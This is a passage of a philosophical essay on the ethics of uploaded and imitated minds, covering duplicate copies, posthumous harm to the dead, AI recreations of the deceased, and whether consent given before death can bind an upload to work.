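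Kent's other reasons are about what makes a good world. To him, a universe with a billion identical Alices seems less interesting than one with a billion different people, and it seems unfair to give Alice many lives when others could have had one. He also notes that Parfit thought dividing into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years lived. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit gave little weight to duplicated life.

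These reasons are much less convincing when the copies are suffering. Variety may make good lives more worth creating, but if each of the 500 servers runs a separate frightened mind, the last is as frightened as the first. So replication futility would excuse the company only if the 500 runs were a single experience.

The difference matters to the company because its test gives every copy the same inputs. If the 500 runs count as one, the expected hardship falls from 4,000 hours to 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours, and the company should use the uploads instead of its staff. If the managers think either count is equally likely to be right, the expected hardship is 2,004 hours, still far more than the 600 for its staff. The uploads would be the better choice only if the managers were more than 85 per cent confident that identical runs count once.

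Most working copies would not be identical, since they would deal with different tasks and different people. But Kent argues that whatever is true of identical lives should be almost true of nearly identical ones. If one of Alice's runs briefly showed her a slightly different shade in one pixel of her visual field, that could not turn a worthless repetition into a valuable new life. Kent sees a danger in defining how similar two lives must be, because someone could use the same measure to claim that certain groups of living people count for less. He suggests that any sensible measure may have to treat every two people now alive as infinitely far apart. Two copies of Ruth that had spent a year in different cities would surely deserve the same protection.

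In his talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks whether being perfectly copyable makes a mind different from a human one. He wonders what it would mean to murder an AI when thousands of copies of its code exist, and how the answer could depend on "a printout in a closet on the other side of the world". He suggests that humans will remain special in being fragile and mortal. But he recognises that people might one day be copied too, and an upload would be such a copy. Kent mentions the possibility that human identity cannot be copied, just as physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state. If so, uploads could not exist, and the problem of copies would not arise.

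Aaronson's point is mainly about death. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity, and that an emulation restored from a backup would suffer only a "partial" death, losing the memories formed since the backup. *New in Draft* likewise suggests that the death of an AI person's duplicate would seem much less tragic the day after copying than later, once the duplicate had lived its own life and changed. On this view, when the company deletes its 500 copies of Ruth after the test, each loses 40 hours of memories and whatever future it would have had, while the saved state survives. That may make the deletions less serious than 500 ordinary deaths, but it would not make the 40 hours before them any less frightening.

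## Can the dead be wronged by what is done with their minds?

Imagine a schoolteacher, Samuel, who went to prison rather than fight and then campaigned against war for fifty years. After his death, the army buys his letters and recordings and trains an imitation on them. The imitation calls eighteen-year-olds in Samuel's voice and urges them to enlist. The imitation feels nothing, so the army does not wrong it. Many people would still say that the army has done something terrible to Samuel, even though he no longer seems to exist.

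### The argument that nothing can harm the dead

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist, and we do not exist once it has come. Heathwood (2025), in *Posthumous Harm*, applies the same reasoning to events after death:

1. An event is bad for a person at a certain time only if the person exists at that time.
2. A person stops existing at death.
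3. So nothing that happens after death is bad for the person who died.

The first step allows the harmful act to come before its victim exists. If a company dumps toxic waste near a house and a child born there two years later falls ill, the company has harmed the child, because she exists when she falls ill. Samuel will not exist at any later time when the army's calls could affect him. The second step assumes that there is no afterlife. If uploads exist, it must also assume that no upload of Samuel is Samuel.

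The same conclusion follows from a separate principle, that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects that person's experience. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, accept this principle. The army's calls cannot change anything Samuel felt, so anyone who thinks the army harms him has to answer both arguments.

### Harm to the person who was alive

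Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejects the principle that what people don't know can't hurt them. He describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. The principle implies that this man has suffered no misfortune. Nagel thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since "the discovery of betrayal makes us unhappy because it is bad to be betrayed".

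Nagel also argues that a misfortune need not belong to a particular moment of someone's life. He imagines a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. The patient is happy as long as he has a full stomach and a dry nappy, but people pity him because they are thinking of the adult he was and could still have been. Nagel concludes that good and bad fortune belong to a person with a history and possibilities, and that some misfortunes lie outside the person's life. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise is "an injury to the dead man".

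The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg reached a similar conclusion in *Harm and Self-Interest* (1977) by defining harm as the invasion of an interest. He distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which is the wanted thing happening, from the pleasant feeling of believing it has happened. The dead cannot have the feeling, but what they wanted may still happen or fail to happen. Feinberg imagined people in a distant part of the country believing a slander about him that he never hears. He then imagined an enemy forging documents after his death to show that he was an adulterer and a plagiarist. He thought the slander would harm his interest in his reputation even though he never learned of it, and he saw no reason why the forgery should not do the same.

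At this stage, Feinberg held that the forger harmed the surviving interest itself, but that interest then belonged to nobody. He later adopted a solution from the philosopher George Pitcher. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains that, for Pitcher, both wrongs and harms fall on the "ante-mortem person", the one who was alive. The army's victim is then the living Samuel, who hated war and wanted no part in it. This solution is consistent with the first step of the Epicurean argument, because Samuel existed when the harm applied to him.

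Pitcher illustrates the idea with the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at fourteen. Pitcher supposes that William had a genetic condition that made an early death inevitable. In that case, Berkeley had the misfortune of being the father of a boy who would die young, even if he never knew it. Pitcher thinks Berkeley would have had the same misfortune if he had died before his son.

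### The worry about backward causation

The army makes its calls after Samuel's death, but on Pitcher's view the harm belongs to Samuel's life, so the effect seems to come before its cause. Luper (2012), in *Retroactive Harms and Wrongs*, sets out the resulting dilemma and then resists it. If the harm occurs during Samuel's life, causation has to run backward, and if it occurs later, the person harmed no longer exists.

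Pitcher answers that a later event can make an earlier description true without causing anything in the past. Writing while Ronald Reagan was president, he said that if the world blew up during the next presidency, it would be true during Reagan's term that Reagan was the penultimate president. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, a smoker who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette. If she smokes another in five years, today's will turn out not to have been her last, but nothing will have travelled back in time to alter it. In the same way, the army's calls make it true that Samuel had a wish that would fail. If having such a wish is itself bad for a person, nothing further needs to happen to Samuel.

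James Stacey Taylor, who defends Epicurus, rejects the comparison. According to Olick's *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, a review of Taylor's 2012 book, Taylor accepts that people can apply some descriptions to the dead in retrospect, as when they establish after a man's death that he was a murderer. But Taylor thinks harm is causal, because it involves making someone worse off, and a later event cannot do that to an earlier life. The dispute about time is therefore largely about what harm is. Taylor's objection is good if harm always requires an effect on the victim, but if a wish's failure can itself be a harm, the army need not cause any further effect.

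Hauskeller raises a different difficulty. If the future is open, it is not yet true that the current president is the penultimate one, since there may be several more. Similarly, if nobody had decided during Samuel's life that the army would use his voice, it was not true then that it would. One possible reply is to say only after the calls have taken place that Samuel's wish failed, without claiming that its failure was settled while he lived.

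Hauskeller also objects that no life would ever be complete. He imagines that someone destroys his great book after his death, that a secret copy makes him famous 200 years later, and that everyone has forgotten him within a thousand years. His life would seem to turn bad, then good, then bad again. Pitcher could answer that only people's knowledge of the life changes. But strangers in the distant future would still help determine how well Samuel's life went, which Hauskeller finds hard to believe. Brain preservation would make the problem more practical, because whoever held a scan of Samuel could keep it for centuries before deciding what to do with it.

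### Boonin's defence and the problem of old wishes

In *Dead Wrong* (2019), David Boonin defends in detail the view that events after a person's death can harm that person. According to Timmerman's review, *David Boonin* (2022), the book begins with the abstract painter Clyfford Still, who worked for most of his life to have his art kept together in one museum and got his wish about thirty years after he died. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that splitting up his roughly 2,400 works and selling them around the world would have harmed him.

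Boonin's argument starts with a living victim. Carol has agreed to be faithful to Bob but secretly has an affair, which never affects his experience. Boonin holds that she harms Bob, and that the best explanation is that she frustrates his desire for her to be faithful. People also have desires about what will happen after they die, and other people's later acts can frustrate those too. Boonin concludes that such acts can harm the dead, and that this harm gives others a moral reason to avoid them.

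He uses the same couple to answer the worry about backward causation. Carol supposedly harms Bob the moment she is unfaithful, even if he is so far away that no physical cause could reach him instantly. Anyone who agrees already accepts that this kind of harm does not work like physical causation. Timmerman thinks the comparison is sound but suspects it may be a better argument against the desire theory than for posthumous harm.

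The theory also has to exclude some desires. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger and strongly wanting him to recover. If the stranger recovers and Parfit never hears of it, Parfit's own life has not plausibly gone better. Boonin therefore counts only desires that are relevant to the person's life. This may exclude Samuel's wish for an end to all war, in which case the army would not harm him by hiring an actor to make the calls. His wish that nobody use his voice to recruit soldiers is much more clearly about him.

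A more serious difficulty is that the dead no longer want anything. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined his six-year-old son deciding to ride a roller coaster when he turns fifty. If the son has lost interest by then, missing the ride does not seem bad for him. Samuel's wish also belongs to the past, which raises the question of why anyone should still respect it.

Defenders of posthumous harm can answer that some wishes depend on the person continuing to have them. The boy presumably wants the ride at fifty only if he still wants it then, but Samuel's wish that the army leave his voice alone did not depend on his continuing to mind. Heathwood replies that even if the boy had insisted on having the ride whether or not he lost interest, missing it would still seem harmless. Defenders can also answer that the boy changed his mind, whereas Samuel merely died. Heathwood replies that the boy's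 old wish would seem just as unimportant if he had lost it through a blow to the head.

None of these answers is entirely satisfactory. Part of the difference may be that a fifty-year-old man, who has wishes of his own, would have to sit through the ride. Nobody has to experience the results of respecting Samuel's wish unless somebody runs an upload of him.

In proving that the harm is real, defenders also risk making it unimportant. Parfit imagined a patient who has forgotten whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. He would reasonably hope he had the ten hours yesterday, because they would be over. If past harms never matter to a present decision, the army could admit that it is adding a harm to Samuel's past and carry on. Heathwood gives some reasons to resist this. Other people may not be entitled to discount a patient's past pain the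 way he does, and the preference for past over future pain may not extend to failed wishes.

Timmerman mainly objects that Boonin's argument will persuade few people who do not already share his starting point. Someone who thinks Carol's secret affair does Bob no harm has little reason to accept the rest. Boonin shows that belief in posthumous harm can be defended against the standard objections, but he does not refute hedonism.

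### How the deniers explain duties to the dead

The chapter *The interests of the dead* opens by quoting the philosopher Ernest Partridge (1981), who held the opposing view: "Nothing happens to the dead." Partridge argued that an interest needs someone with a stake in the outcome, so it ends when that person dies. He agreed with Feinberg that slandering the dead is no different from slandering a living person whom the slander never affects. To be consistent, he concluded that neither person is harmed, which is hard to accept.

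Partridge still thought there were limits on what people may say about the dead or do to them. People can imagine the world after their deaths and care about what happens in it, so they make wills and ask for promises. They can rely on these only if survivors generally respect them, and the survivors will want the same protection for their own wishes. Joan Callahan, who also denies that people can be harmed after death, similarly explains the duty to respect wills through practices that serve the living.

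Taylor goes further and holds that nobody can harm or wrong the dead. When a person's project fails after their death, he calls this a harm *for* the person, because it thwarts an interest, but not a harm *to* the person, because it doesn't affect their experience. Olick suspects that this distinction makes no real difference. But Taylor thinks the case against taking organs from people who never gave permission is much weaker if the dead can't be harmed. The same reasoning would weaken the case against scanning their brains.

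Hauskeller takes the middle position that the army could wrong Samuel without harming him. He compares wronging someone to remembering them, which people can do long after the person has gone, and harming someone to kicking them, which requires them to be there. This fits the common belief that breaking a promise to a dead man betrays him, even if it does him no harm. But Heathwood points out that doubts about whether someone who no longer exists can be a victim may apply to wrongs as well, since someone could argue that a person must exist when others violate his rights.

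### The pacifist's imitation and his upload

If Pitcher or Boonin is right, Samuel himself has a complaint about the imitation, but if the dead cannot be wronged, only the living have one. Samuel's daughter may be distressed to hear her father's voice recruiting soldiers, and neighbours may tell her that he must have changed his mind. The young people who answer the telephone may enlist because they believe a famous pacifist has come to support the war. Other campaigners may worry that the army will do the same to them, and may stop recording their speeches. On Partridge's theory, this last complaint matters because living people want some assurance about what will happen after they die.

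These complaints become much weaker if Samuel had no family and the army hides where the voice came from, because nobody is distressed and no campaigner loses confidence. Someone who denies that the dead can be wronged can still say that the army has broken a rule that everyone has reason to want. But on that view the army has wronged the living people who depend on the rule, not Samuel, and many people would find this a strange account of what is wrong with the calls. The secret case is therefore some evidence that the dead can be wronged, although Partridge would warn that readers know about the deception and may be imagining how Samuel would feel if he knew too.

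Suppose the army scans Samuel's preserved brain and starts a conscious upload. The upload refuses to make the calls, so the army threatens to leave it alone in an empty simulation until it agrees. The upload now has a complaint of its own, which even people who deny that the dead can be wronged have no reason to reject. Epicurus' argument depends on there being nobody left to harm, and the army has created or revived somebody.

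If the upload is Samuel, he survived his death, and the army can harm him in the ordinary way. Even Taylor, who accepts harms that affect experience, could agree that the army harms him. If the upload is someone new, both may be victims, the upload because it suffers from the threats and Samuel because his wish is not fulfilled. Taylor would count only the upload as a victim.

An upload that is willing to do the work has no complaint of its own, but Samuel may still have one. Suppose the upload reads about a recent invasion, decides that pacifism is a mistake and volunteers to make the calls. If it is Samuel, he has changed his mind, and his former refusal is much like the boy's old wish for a roller-coaster ride. If it is someone new, it is entitled to its own opinion about war, but it has no right to present that opinion as Samuel's. It could respect his wish by recruiting under its own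 name and in a different voice.

The army might also edit the upload until it liked war. Heathwood's example of the blow to the head suggests that a wish may stop mattering even when the person loses it by accident. In Nagel's example of the brain injury, however, the earlier adult is the victim even though the patient is content. Nagel's example is the better guide because the army would be deliberately removing Samuel's objection in order to do what he objected to, and could hardly use the missing objection as an excuse.

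### What people already do with the dead

People already use imitations of the dead, so there is some evidence of how they treat posthumous wishes in practice. Divon and Pentzold (2025), in *Artificially alive*, analysed 50 cases from the United States, Europe, the Near East and East Asia in which generative AI recreated people who had died. They identified three main types:

- *Spectacularization* restages dead celebrities for entertainment, as in a live tour by an AI-generated Whitney Houston.
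- *Sociopoliticization* brings back victims of violence for political or commemorative purposes. In one American case, an AI version of a man killed in a road-rage incident addressed a court.
- *Mundanization* lets ordinary people talk to dead relatives and partners through chatbots or synthetic media.

Divon and Pentzold use the term "spectral labor" for the way companies and others extract and make money from the data, likeness and emotional appeal of the dead without their consent. The transfer of value is real, since a singer's estate or a technology firm can earn money from a performance the singer never gave. But the dead singer does no work when an imitation of her performs, whereas an upload of her might do work.

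Fifty selected cases can show that these practices exist and how they differ, but not how common they are, what proportion of the dead would have objected, or whether one type is growing faster than the others. AlphaGalileo's *Artificially Alive*, a press release about the study, nevertheless describes mundanization as "fast-growing". The cases also cannot settle the argument with Epicurus. They show that the living care what happens to the dead, which Partridge never denied, and calling the dead exploited already assumes that they have interests.

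Another case in the press release is the use of AI to revive a figure such as the American political activist Charlie Kirk to continue spreading his ideology. Unlike in Samuel's case, the imitation would continue the dead man's campaign instead of opposing it. On a desire theory, this could even benefit him if he had wanted it. But he could not correct the imitation if it said something he would have rejected, and his audience might not realize he would have rejected it.

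A large platform could make such imitations routine. In 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filed a patent on using a language model to simulate a user's posts and chats after their death. Meta later said that "we have no plans to move forward with this example", according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Patent to Simulate Dead People*. Divon told 404 Media that most of the recreations in his study were small projects by families, museums, advocacy groups or start-ups, whereas Meta's proposal would build the practice into a social network. He worries that the platform could treat a dead user's failure to object as agreement, and asks whether people will have a digital version of a "do not resuscitate" order.

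### Whose interest the law protects

Divon says the law usually treats a dead person's data either as property for someone to inherit or as a matter of privacy. Laws on digital replicas mostly take the property approach. California's Civil Code gives heirs, or whoever else the dead person chose, control over commercial uses of a voice or likeness for 70 years. Since January 2025 it has also covered unauthorised digital replicas in films and sound recordings. These protections apply only if the person's identity had commercial value at death or gained it because of the death, so an obscure schoolteacher might have none. Since 2021, New York has protected performers against some digital replicas for 40 years after their death. The NO FAKES Act, which US senators reintroduced in April 2025, proposed a national right over digital replicas that would also pass to heirs.

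Privacy law often protects neither the dead nor their heirs. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover the personal data of dead people, though member states may make their own rules. *Privacy law and the dead* uses Boonin's theory to argue for a privacy right that survives death, and tests the idea on cases from the United States, England and Wales, and the European Court of Human Rights. Such a right would protect the dead person's interest even if the heirs preferred to sell the data.

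Legislators wrote the replica laws for voices and images, not brain scans. Even where those laws apply, a right that heirs can sell protects a dead person only if the heirs share that person's wishes. If Samuel's voice was valuable, his daughter could either license it to recruiters or refuse. He could have reduced the risk of her licensing it against his wishes by leaving the rights to someone else.

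## Can a person agree before death to being used afterwards?

People who don't want to leave the decision to their heirs could sign a permission or a refusal that takes effect at death. Suppose Miriam, a history lecturer, learns she has an incurable illness. A university offers to pay to preserve her brain, and in return she agrees to teach for fifty years if uploading ever becomes possible. Eighty years after her death, the university scans the brain and starts three copies, in Cardiff, Lyon and Toronto. The copies in Cardiff and Lyon begin preparing lectures, but the one in Toronto reads the agreement and refuses to teach.

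### What valid consent requires

In medicine and research, consent normally counts only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, decides without undue pressure, agrees to the particular use and remains free to change her mind. Miriam's agreement is weak on all four points, mostly because the use is so far in the future.

*Information.* Nobody could tell Miriam how it feels to wake as an upload, whereas a surgeon can describe an operation because other patients have been through it. Nor could anyone tell her who would own the university's servers in eighty years, or what the law would then let an owner do. If human emulation arrives around 2125, the median guess in the 2025 survey of neuroscientists, someone who signs today would be agreeing to work in a society as remote from her own as that of the 1920s.

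Tissue banks handle a milder version of this problem through broad consent, in which donors agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet. This is reasonable for a blood sample, which cannot suffer and whose donor mainly risks a loss of privacy. Broad consent is harder to justify for an upload, which would have to live through whatever uses its holder later chose.

Suppose a university offers to preserve Miriam, who is dying, as an upload if she agrees that the upload will work for it. She may see the offer as her only chance to go on living. That alone does not invalidate her choice, since patients agree to dangerous surgery for the same reason. But people with enough money could buy preservation without promising any labour, so agreements like hers would come mostly from people who could not afford to do that.

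The scope of the agreement is unclear. It sets a term of fifty years but doesn't specify whether these are subjective or calendar years. At 1,000 times human speed, an upload would finish fifty subjective years of teaching in about 18 days. If the term ran by the calendar, it would teach for 50,000 subjective years. The agreement also doesn't mention making three copies or selling the files, and a person who agrees to be scanned can easily lose control of the scan, as happens in the short story "Lena".

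A volunteer in a drug trial can withdraw. Miriam could cancel her agreement while she was alive, but after her death only the uploads can object, and they can stop only if the university gives them a way to. If the university deletes uploads that refuse to work, an upload's agreement shows only that it would rather teach than be deleted.

Validly refusing is much easier than validly consenting. Someone who forbids every use of her brain does not need to know what the uses would be, and nobody has to work because of her decision. She may still be making a mistake, since she could miss a second life she would have enjoyed.

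### Permission to preserve, to run and to employ

Miriam signed once but gave three permissions: to preserve her brain, to scan and run it, and to put the upload to work. A person could give the first and refuse the others. Some people donate their brains so that scientists can study a disease, and have no reason to expect anyone to run an upload of them. Others pay for preservation because they hope to wake up again. If they think uploading would achieve that, they presumably want someone to run the upload, but they have not agreed to let it be put to work.

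It is unclear who can consent to running an upload, because a new mind cannot agree to its own creation. *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the technology ethics think tank IEET, offers two answers. It discusses "mindclones", conscious software versions of people built from their stored data, but the reasoning also applies to brain scans. The first answer is that a person and her mindclone are the same person, so requesting one is like authorising plastic surgery on herself. The second is that a guardian, such as an ethics committee, can consent for a mind that cannot yet speak for itself, as parents do for a newborn.

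A guardian must care more about the new mind's interests than about the success of the experiment. Miriam's university could not meet this condition, because it wants a teacher. A guardian's consent would not cover the job either, just as parents can agree to medical treatment for a baby but cannot commit the baby to fifty years of employment.

IEET also proposes that developers wake a mind in stages. A committee would first approve waking a small part of its consciousness for a short time, much as drug trials start with a very small dose. Developers would put the mind into "sleep-mode" if their instruments showed a serious problem. This might prevent some suffering, but nobody knows how to switch on a small part of a person's consciousness, or whether that part would suffer less than the whole.

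Permission to employ an upload has to come from whoever will do the work, so Miriam's signature could cover the job only if the copies are the same person as her. The same applies to the agreement Ruth signed to design bridges.

### How donated bodies ended up in blast tests

Permission can fail even when the uses are familiar and donors can refuse some of them. *A business where human bodies were butchered, packaged and sold* (Shiffman, Levinson and Grow, 2017), a Reuters investigation, reports that the company Biological Resource Center, in Phoenix, Arizona, received about 5,000 bodies between 2005 and early 2014 and distributed more than 20,000 body parts. Donors could tick a box to refuse military or destructive tests, but the investigation found that US Army experiments used bodies or parts from at least 20 donors without their consent. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the company had misled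 the Army.

Jim Stauffer donated the body of his mother, Doris, who had had Alzheimer's disease, hoping to help find a cure. He says he ticked a box ruling out non-medical uses. ABC15, a local television station, reported that a body donation company collected the body within 45 minutes of her death. According to Phoenix New Times' *Human Chop Shop Owes $58M to Plaintiffs in Body Donation Lawsuit*, the company cremated one of her hands, sent him the ashes and sold the rest of her body to the military. By Stauffer's account, testers strapped the body into a chair and set off an explosion underneath it to study what a roadside bomb does to people in a vehicle. He found out three years later, when Reuters reporters called him.

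Conrad Patrick and Leon Small had each filled out a form refusing military tests on his body. Days after they died, an employee of the company telephoned their widows and persuaded them to change the forms. "I didn't understand what they were talking about," Dona Patrick told Reuters, but she agreed. The company sold both men's heads and spines for the Army project. They were not used in the tests only because the Army stopped testing when it learned that investigators had raided the company.

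The wording of the forms caused other failures. According to his partner, Fidel Silva agreed to donate "tissue" after a hospice worker assured him this meant small samples. The company removed his head and both arms. The forms also let the company choose its customers but did not state that those customers could resell what they bought. In 2012 and 2013, it sold at least 961 parts to three middlemen. The company offered free cremation in return for a body, and most donors came from neighbourhoods with below-average incomes. Shiffman and colleagues therefore also give some evidence of how poverty affects such agreements.

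The company's owner, Stephen Gore, pleaded guilty in 2015 and received probation. Reuters described his offence as misleading customers by sending them contaminated specimens, while AZAPP Blog's *Aloia v. Gore* (2022) also mentions unauthorised tissue. In a civil case in November 2019, a jury found for 10 of the 21 plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyer told the Associated Press he believed the other 11 lost because they had not testified. Judge Howe, who wrote the later appeal opinion, put the award at $8.5 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages.

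The trial court cut the punitive damages to $8.5 million. In February 2022, the Arizona Court of Appeals vacated that reduction because Gore had missed the deadline for seeking a new trial. In *Court of Appeals Reinstates Full $58.5 Million Judgment Against Body Brokers* (2022), the families' lawyers at Burg Simpson described this as the return of the full judgment. The court decided the appeal on procedural grounds and did not decide what the company had owed the dead.

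We can't tell from one dishonest company how often donors' instructions are not followed. But the holder of a brain scan could get around them in the same ways, by reinterpreting a vague word, asking a grieving relative to amend the form, or selling the scan to a buyer who never saw the form. The misuse would also be harder to detect. Investigators in Phoenix found ten tons of frozen remains, whereas a stolen copy of a scan could run on a private server while the original file stayed where it was.

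### Can an earlier self decide for a later one?

Hospitals already follow advance directives, in which people say what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended such directives in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, a woman with dementia who seemed very happy. He thought that if Margo had, before her illness, refused treatment for any other life-threatening disease she might develop, doctors should respect that refusal. In his view, Margo still had an interest in pleasant experiences, but she also had "critical interests" in her life going as she believed a good life should, and only the earlier Margo could judge those.

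Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that people sign directives knowing little about life with dementia, and that many never plan their lives as a whole. She thought doctors should give more weight to the patient in front of them, who was enjoying her life.

Dworkin's argument does not support the university, because it puts the earlier decision first only when the later patient has lost the ability to judge her life as a whole. The upload in Toronto has as much of that ability as Miriam did when she signed, and Dworkin accepted that competent people can change their minds. So on his view as well as Dresser's, the refusal should prevail.

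Dworkin and Dresser would disagree about a damaged upload. Suppose Miriam had written that nobody should run her brain if the scan was poor, and the university started a confused but cheerful upload anyway. Dworkin's reasoning supports stopping the upload because Miriam didn't want it run, while Dresser's supports letting it continue because it is content and would gain nothing from having her wish followed.

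Allen Buchanan's *Advance Directives and the Personal Identity Problem* (1988) considers what happens to a directive if dementia destroys so much memory and character that the patient is no longer the person who signed it. The directive would then seem to have no more authority over her than over a stranger. Buchanan replies that a person can survive a great deal of psychological loss. He argues that when the loss is so great that the signer no longer exists, usually only a living body remains, not another person, and her directive can govern that body much as a will governs property.

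His reply does not work for uploads. Miriam may no longer exist, but each of the three copies can read, argue and make plans. If they are not Miriam, they are other people, and she had no right to leave instructions for their use as if they were her property.

### Selling one's own future

Suppose instead that an upload would be Miriam herself, provided it was the only one. The university could then say that it is only asking her to keep her own promise. But if she is never allowed to leave, her agreement starts to resemble a contract to become a slave, at least for fifty years.

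In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually let people make their own choices because we respect their freedom, but this choice gives up all later use of that freedom. Mill concluded that liberty cannot require a person to be "free not to be free". He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that promises of personal service should be legally binding only for a limited time. Mill's argument is strongest against a contract with no end. Miriam's contract ends after fifty years, but that is longer than most careers, and the university controls the upload's clock.

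Robert Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He considered whether a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery and wrote, "I believe that it would." On his theory people own themselves, and owners can sell what they own. But he added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another. So even on Nozick's view, Miriam could bind the upload in Toronto only if that upload is Miriam.

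Joel Feinberg took a position between these two. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he argued that the state may stop adults from harming themselves only when their choice is not voluntary enough. He accepted that someone could choose slavery voluntarily, but thought the choice so strange, and a mistake about it so terrible, that the state has good reason to presume it was not voluntary and refuse to enforce the contract. Feinberg's approach suits Miriam's case best because it does not require anyone to deny that she knew what she wanted. She was dying, had no information about an upload's life and could not return to renegotiate, which is enough to doubt that she voluntarily accepted fifty years without a way out.

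### The upload in Toronto

What the upload in Toronto owes the university depends on its relation to Miriam.

If people cannot survive uploading, none of the copies is Miriam and none of them promised anything. The same is true if a person survives only when she has a single successor, because the university started three copies. The university might have a claim against Miriam's estate for the cost of preserving her brain, but not against the copies. Those in Cardiff and Lyon teach by choice and are free to stop.

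If the university had started only the upload in Toronto, and a lone upload would be Miriam, then she has broken her promise after accepting the benefit and may owe something for that. But courts in common-law countries rarely force people to perform personal services, and usually award money instead. This remedy would be dangerous for an upload, which might have nothing except its labour and could have to return to teaching for fifty years to pay off a large enough debt.

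If Miriam has survived as all three copies without being identical to any of them, as Parfit's view allows, each has some connection to her promise. She promised only one fifty-year career, so the copies would owe 16 years and 8 months each if they shared it equally, even if the university claimed fifty years from each. The copies in Cardiff and Lyon could also fulfil the whole promise by teaching for 25 years each. Whatever its share, the copy in Toronto could owe compensation without being forced to teach, just as Miriam could if she had only one upload.

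In IEET's view, a mindclone and its original are one consciousness spread over two substrates, so the three uploads would presumably be one Miriam in three places. She has then agreed twice and refused once, but the two agreements don't outweigh the refusal. If a patient agrees to an operation on Monday and Tuesday but objects on the operating table, the surgeon should stop. Likewise, anyone using the uploads should stop using at least the one that refuses.

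None of these views permits the university to force the upload in Toronto to teach. They differ only on whether the upload was wrong to refuse and who should bear the loss. The university can reduce that loss in advance by preserving people without relying on their future labour, even if it hopes they will teach.

### Why an upload's agreement may not be enough

The university might accept the refusal, delete the copy in Toronto and start another from the same scan. It could repeat this, changing the greeting, the room or the news it mentions first, until a copy agreed. It could then truthfully say that its Toronto lecturer had consented. If each copy had only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, 44 attempts would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one agreement.

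Bostrom and Shulman claim that nobody should use an AI capable of informed consent for work without obtaining that consent. Under this rule, Miriam's signature could not replace the copies' own consent, since an accurate upload of a competent adult could understand an offer and answer it. They also claim that informed consent is "not reliably sufficient" to protect digital minds, even minds as capable as a human adult's.

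One reason is that someone may have engineered the consent. The university does this when it keeps restarting the scan, and would do it more directly if it edited a copy to be agreeable. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI with particular motivations is not generally wrong, but they advise against creating a mind whose life would probably be miserable, even if the mind itself approves. Someone therefore has to check how the upload is faring as well as what it has agreed to.

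Their other reason is that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" if employers wanted such workers. Imagine that a firm offers harsh terms to uploads of 1,000 different people, and all but one refuse. The firm then starts 100,000 copies of the one who accepted, and each copy accepts too. Every worker has consented to terms that 99.9 per cent of the people asked had turned down.

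When most living people refuse terrible working conditions, they give some protection even to those who would accept almost anything, because a firm that can't find enough staff has to improve conditions for everybody. Copying uploaded minds removes that protection, because a firm can fill every vacancy with copies of one person who agreed.

Some uploads may really want to work. If the copy in Cardiff loves teaching, it may feel insulted when an official decides that its agreement does not count. The law could avoid much of this problem by restricting holders rather than willing uploads. For example, it could forbid holders from restarting a scan after the upload refuses, or limit how many copies they can make on one person's consent.

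### People who left no instructions

Most of the dead never said whether anyone could upload them. A society could let their families decide, presume they agreed, or forbid any use without their recorded permission.

Families often know what a dead person valued, but they may also be grieving or in need of money. Carl Öhman, who writes about AI imitations of the dead, uses the example of "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a widow, Martha, orders a chatbot of her partner, Ash. He lists her moral authority to "resurrect" Ash among the usual ethical questions, but thinks these debates tend to overlook the anonymous firm that sells her the service. In Phoenix, too, it was the company that telephoned the widows. Relatives can give useful evidence of what the dead person wanted, and letting them refuse a use would do little harm, but a firm could much more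 easily exploit a power to authorise uses the person never mentioned.

Some evidence of public opinion comes from an online experiment in August 2023 with 222 US adults who had passed two comprehension checks. They read about Catherine, a woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and images. Respondents rated how socially acceptable this was on a five-point scale, first without knowing Catherine's wishes and then assuming her parents had agreed. Finally, about half learned that Catherine had agreed while alive, and the rest that she had objected.

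| What respondents knew | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catherine's wishes were unknown | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Her parents had agreed | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Catherine had agreed | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Catherine had objected | 3% | 8% | 89% |

After adjustment for respondents' backgrounds and attitudes, acceptance was about 2.1 points higher when Catherine had agreed than when she had objected. Her parents' permission made much less difference. When respondents imagined being Catherine, 59 per cent would not want their friends to recreate them and 28 per cent would. Only 17 per cent would agree to the recreation if they imagined being the parents of a dead daughter.

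The experiment used a single story and had no comparison group that was told nothing further about Catherine's wishes. It also concerned an imitation, so it provides little direct evidence about uploads. But a quarter of the participants who knew that Catherine had agreed still found the recreation unacceptable, and there is little reason to think they would be more accepting of putting a conscious upload of her to work.

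These answers give some support to an opt-in rule, which forbids recreation unless the person recorded permission. Recording a wish takes effort, and many people will not bother. Suppose a woman would pay £30 to prevent anyone from recreating her, but £50 to avoid the effort of recording her wish. She would record nothing, so a company could recreate her under an opt-out rule but not under an opt-in rule. When most people dislike the idea of being recreated, an opt-in rule therefore produces fewer unwanted recreations and less paperwork.

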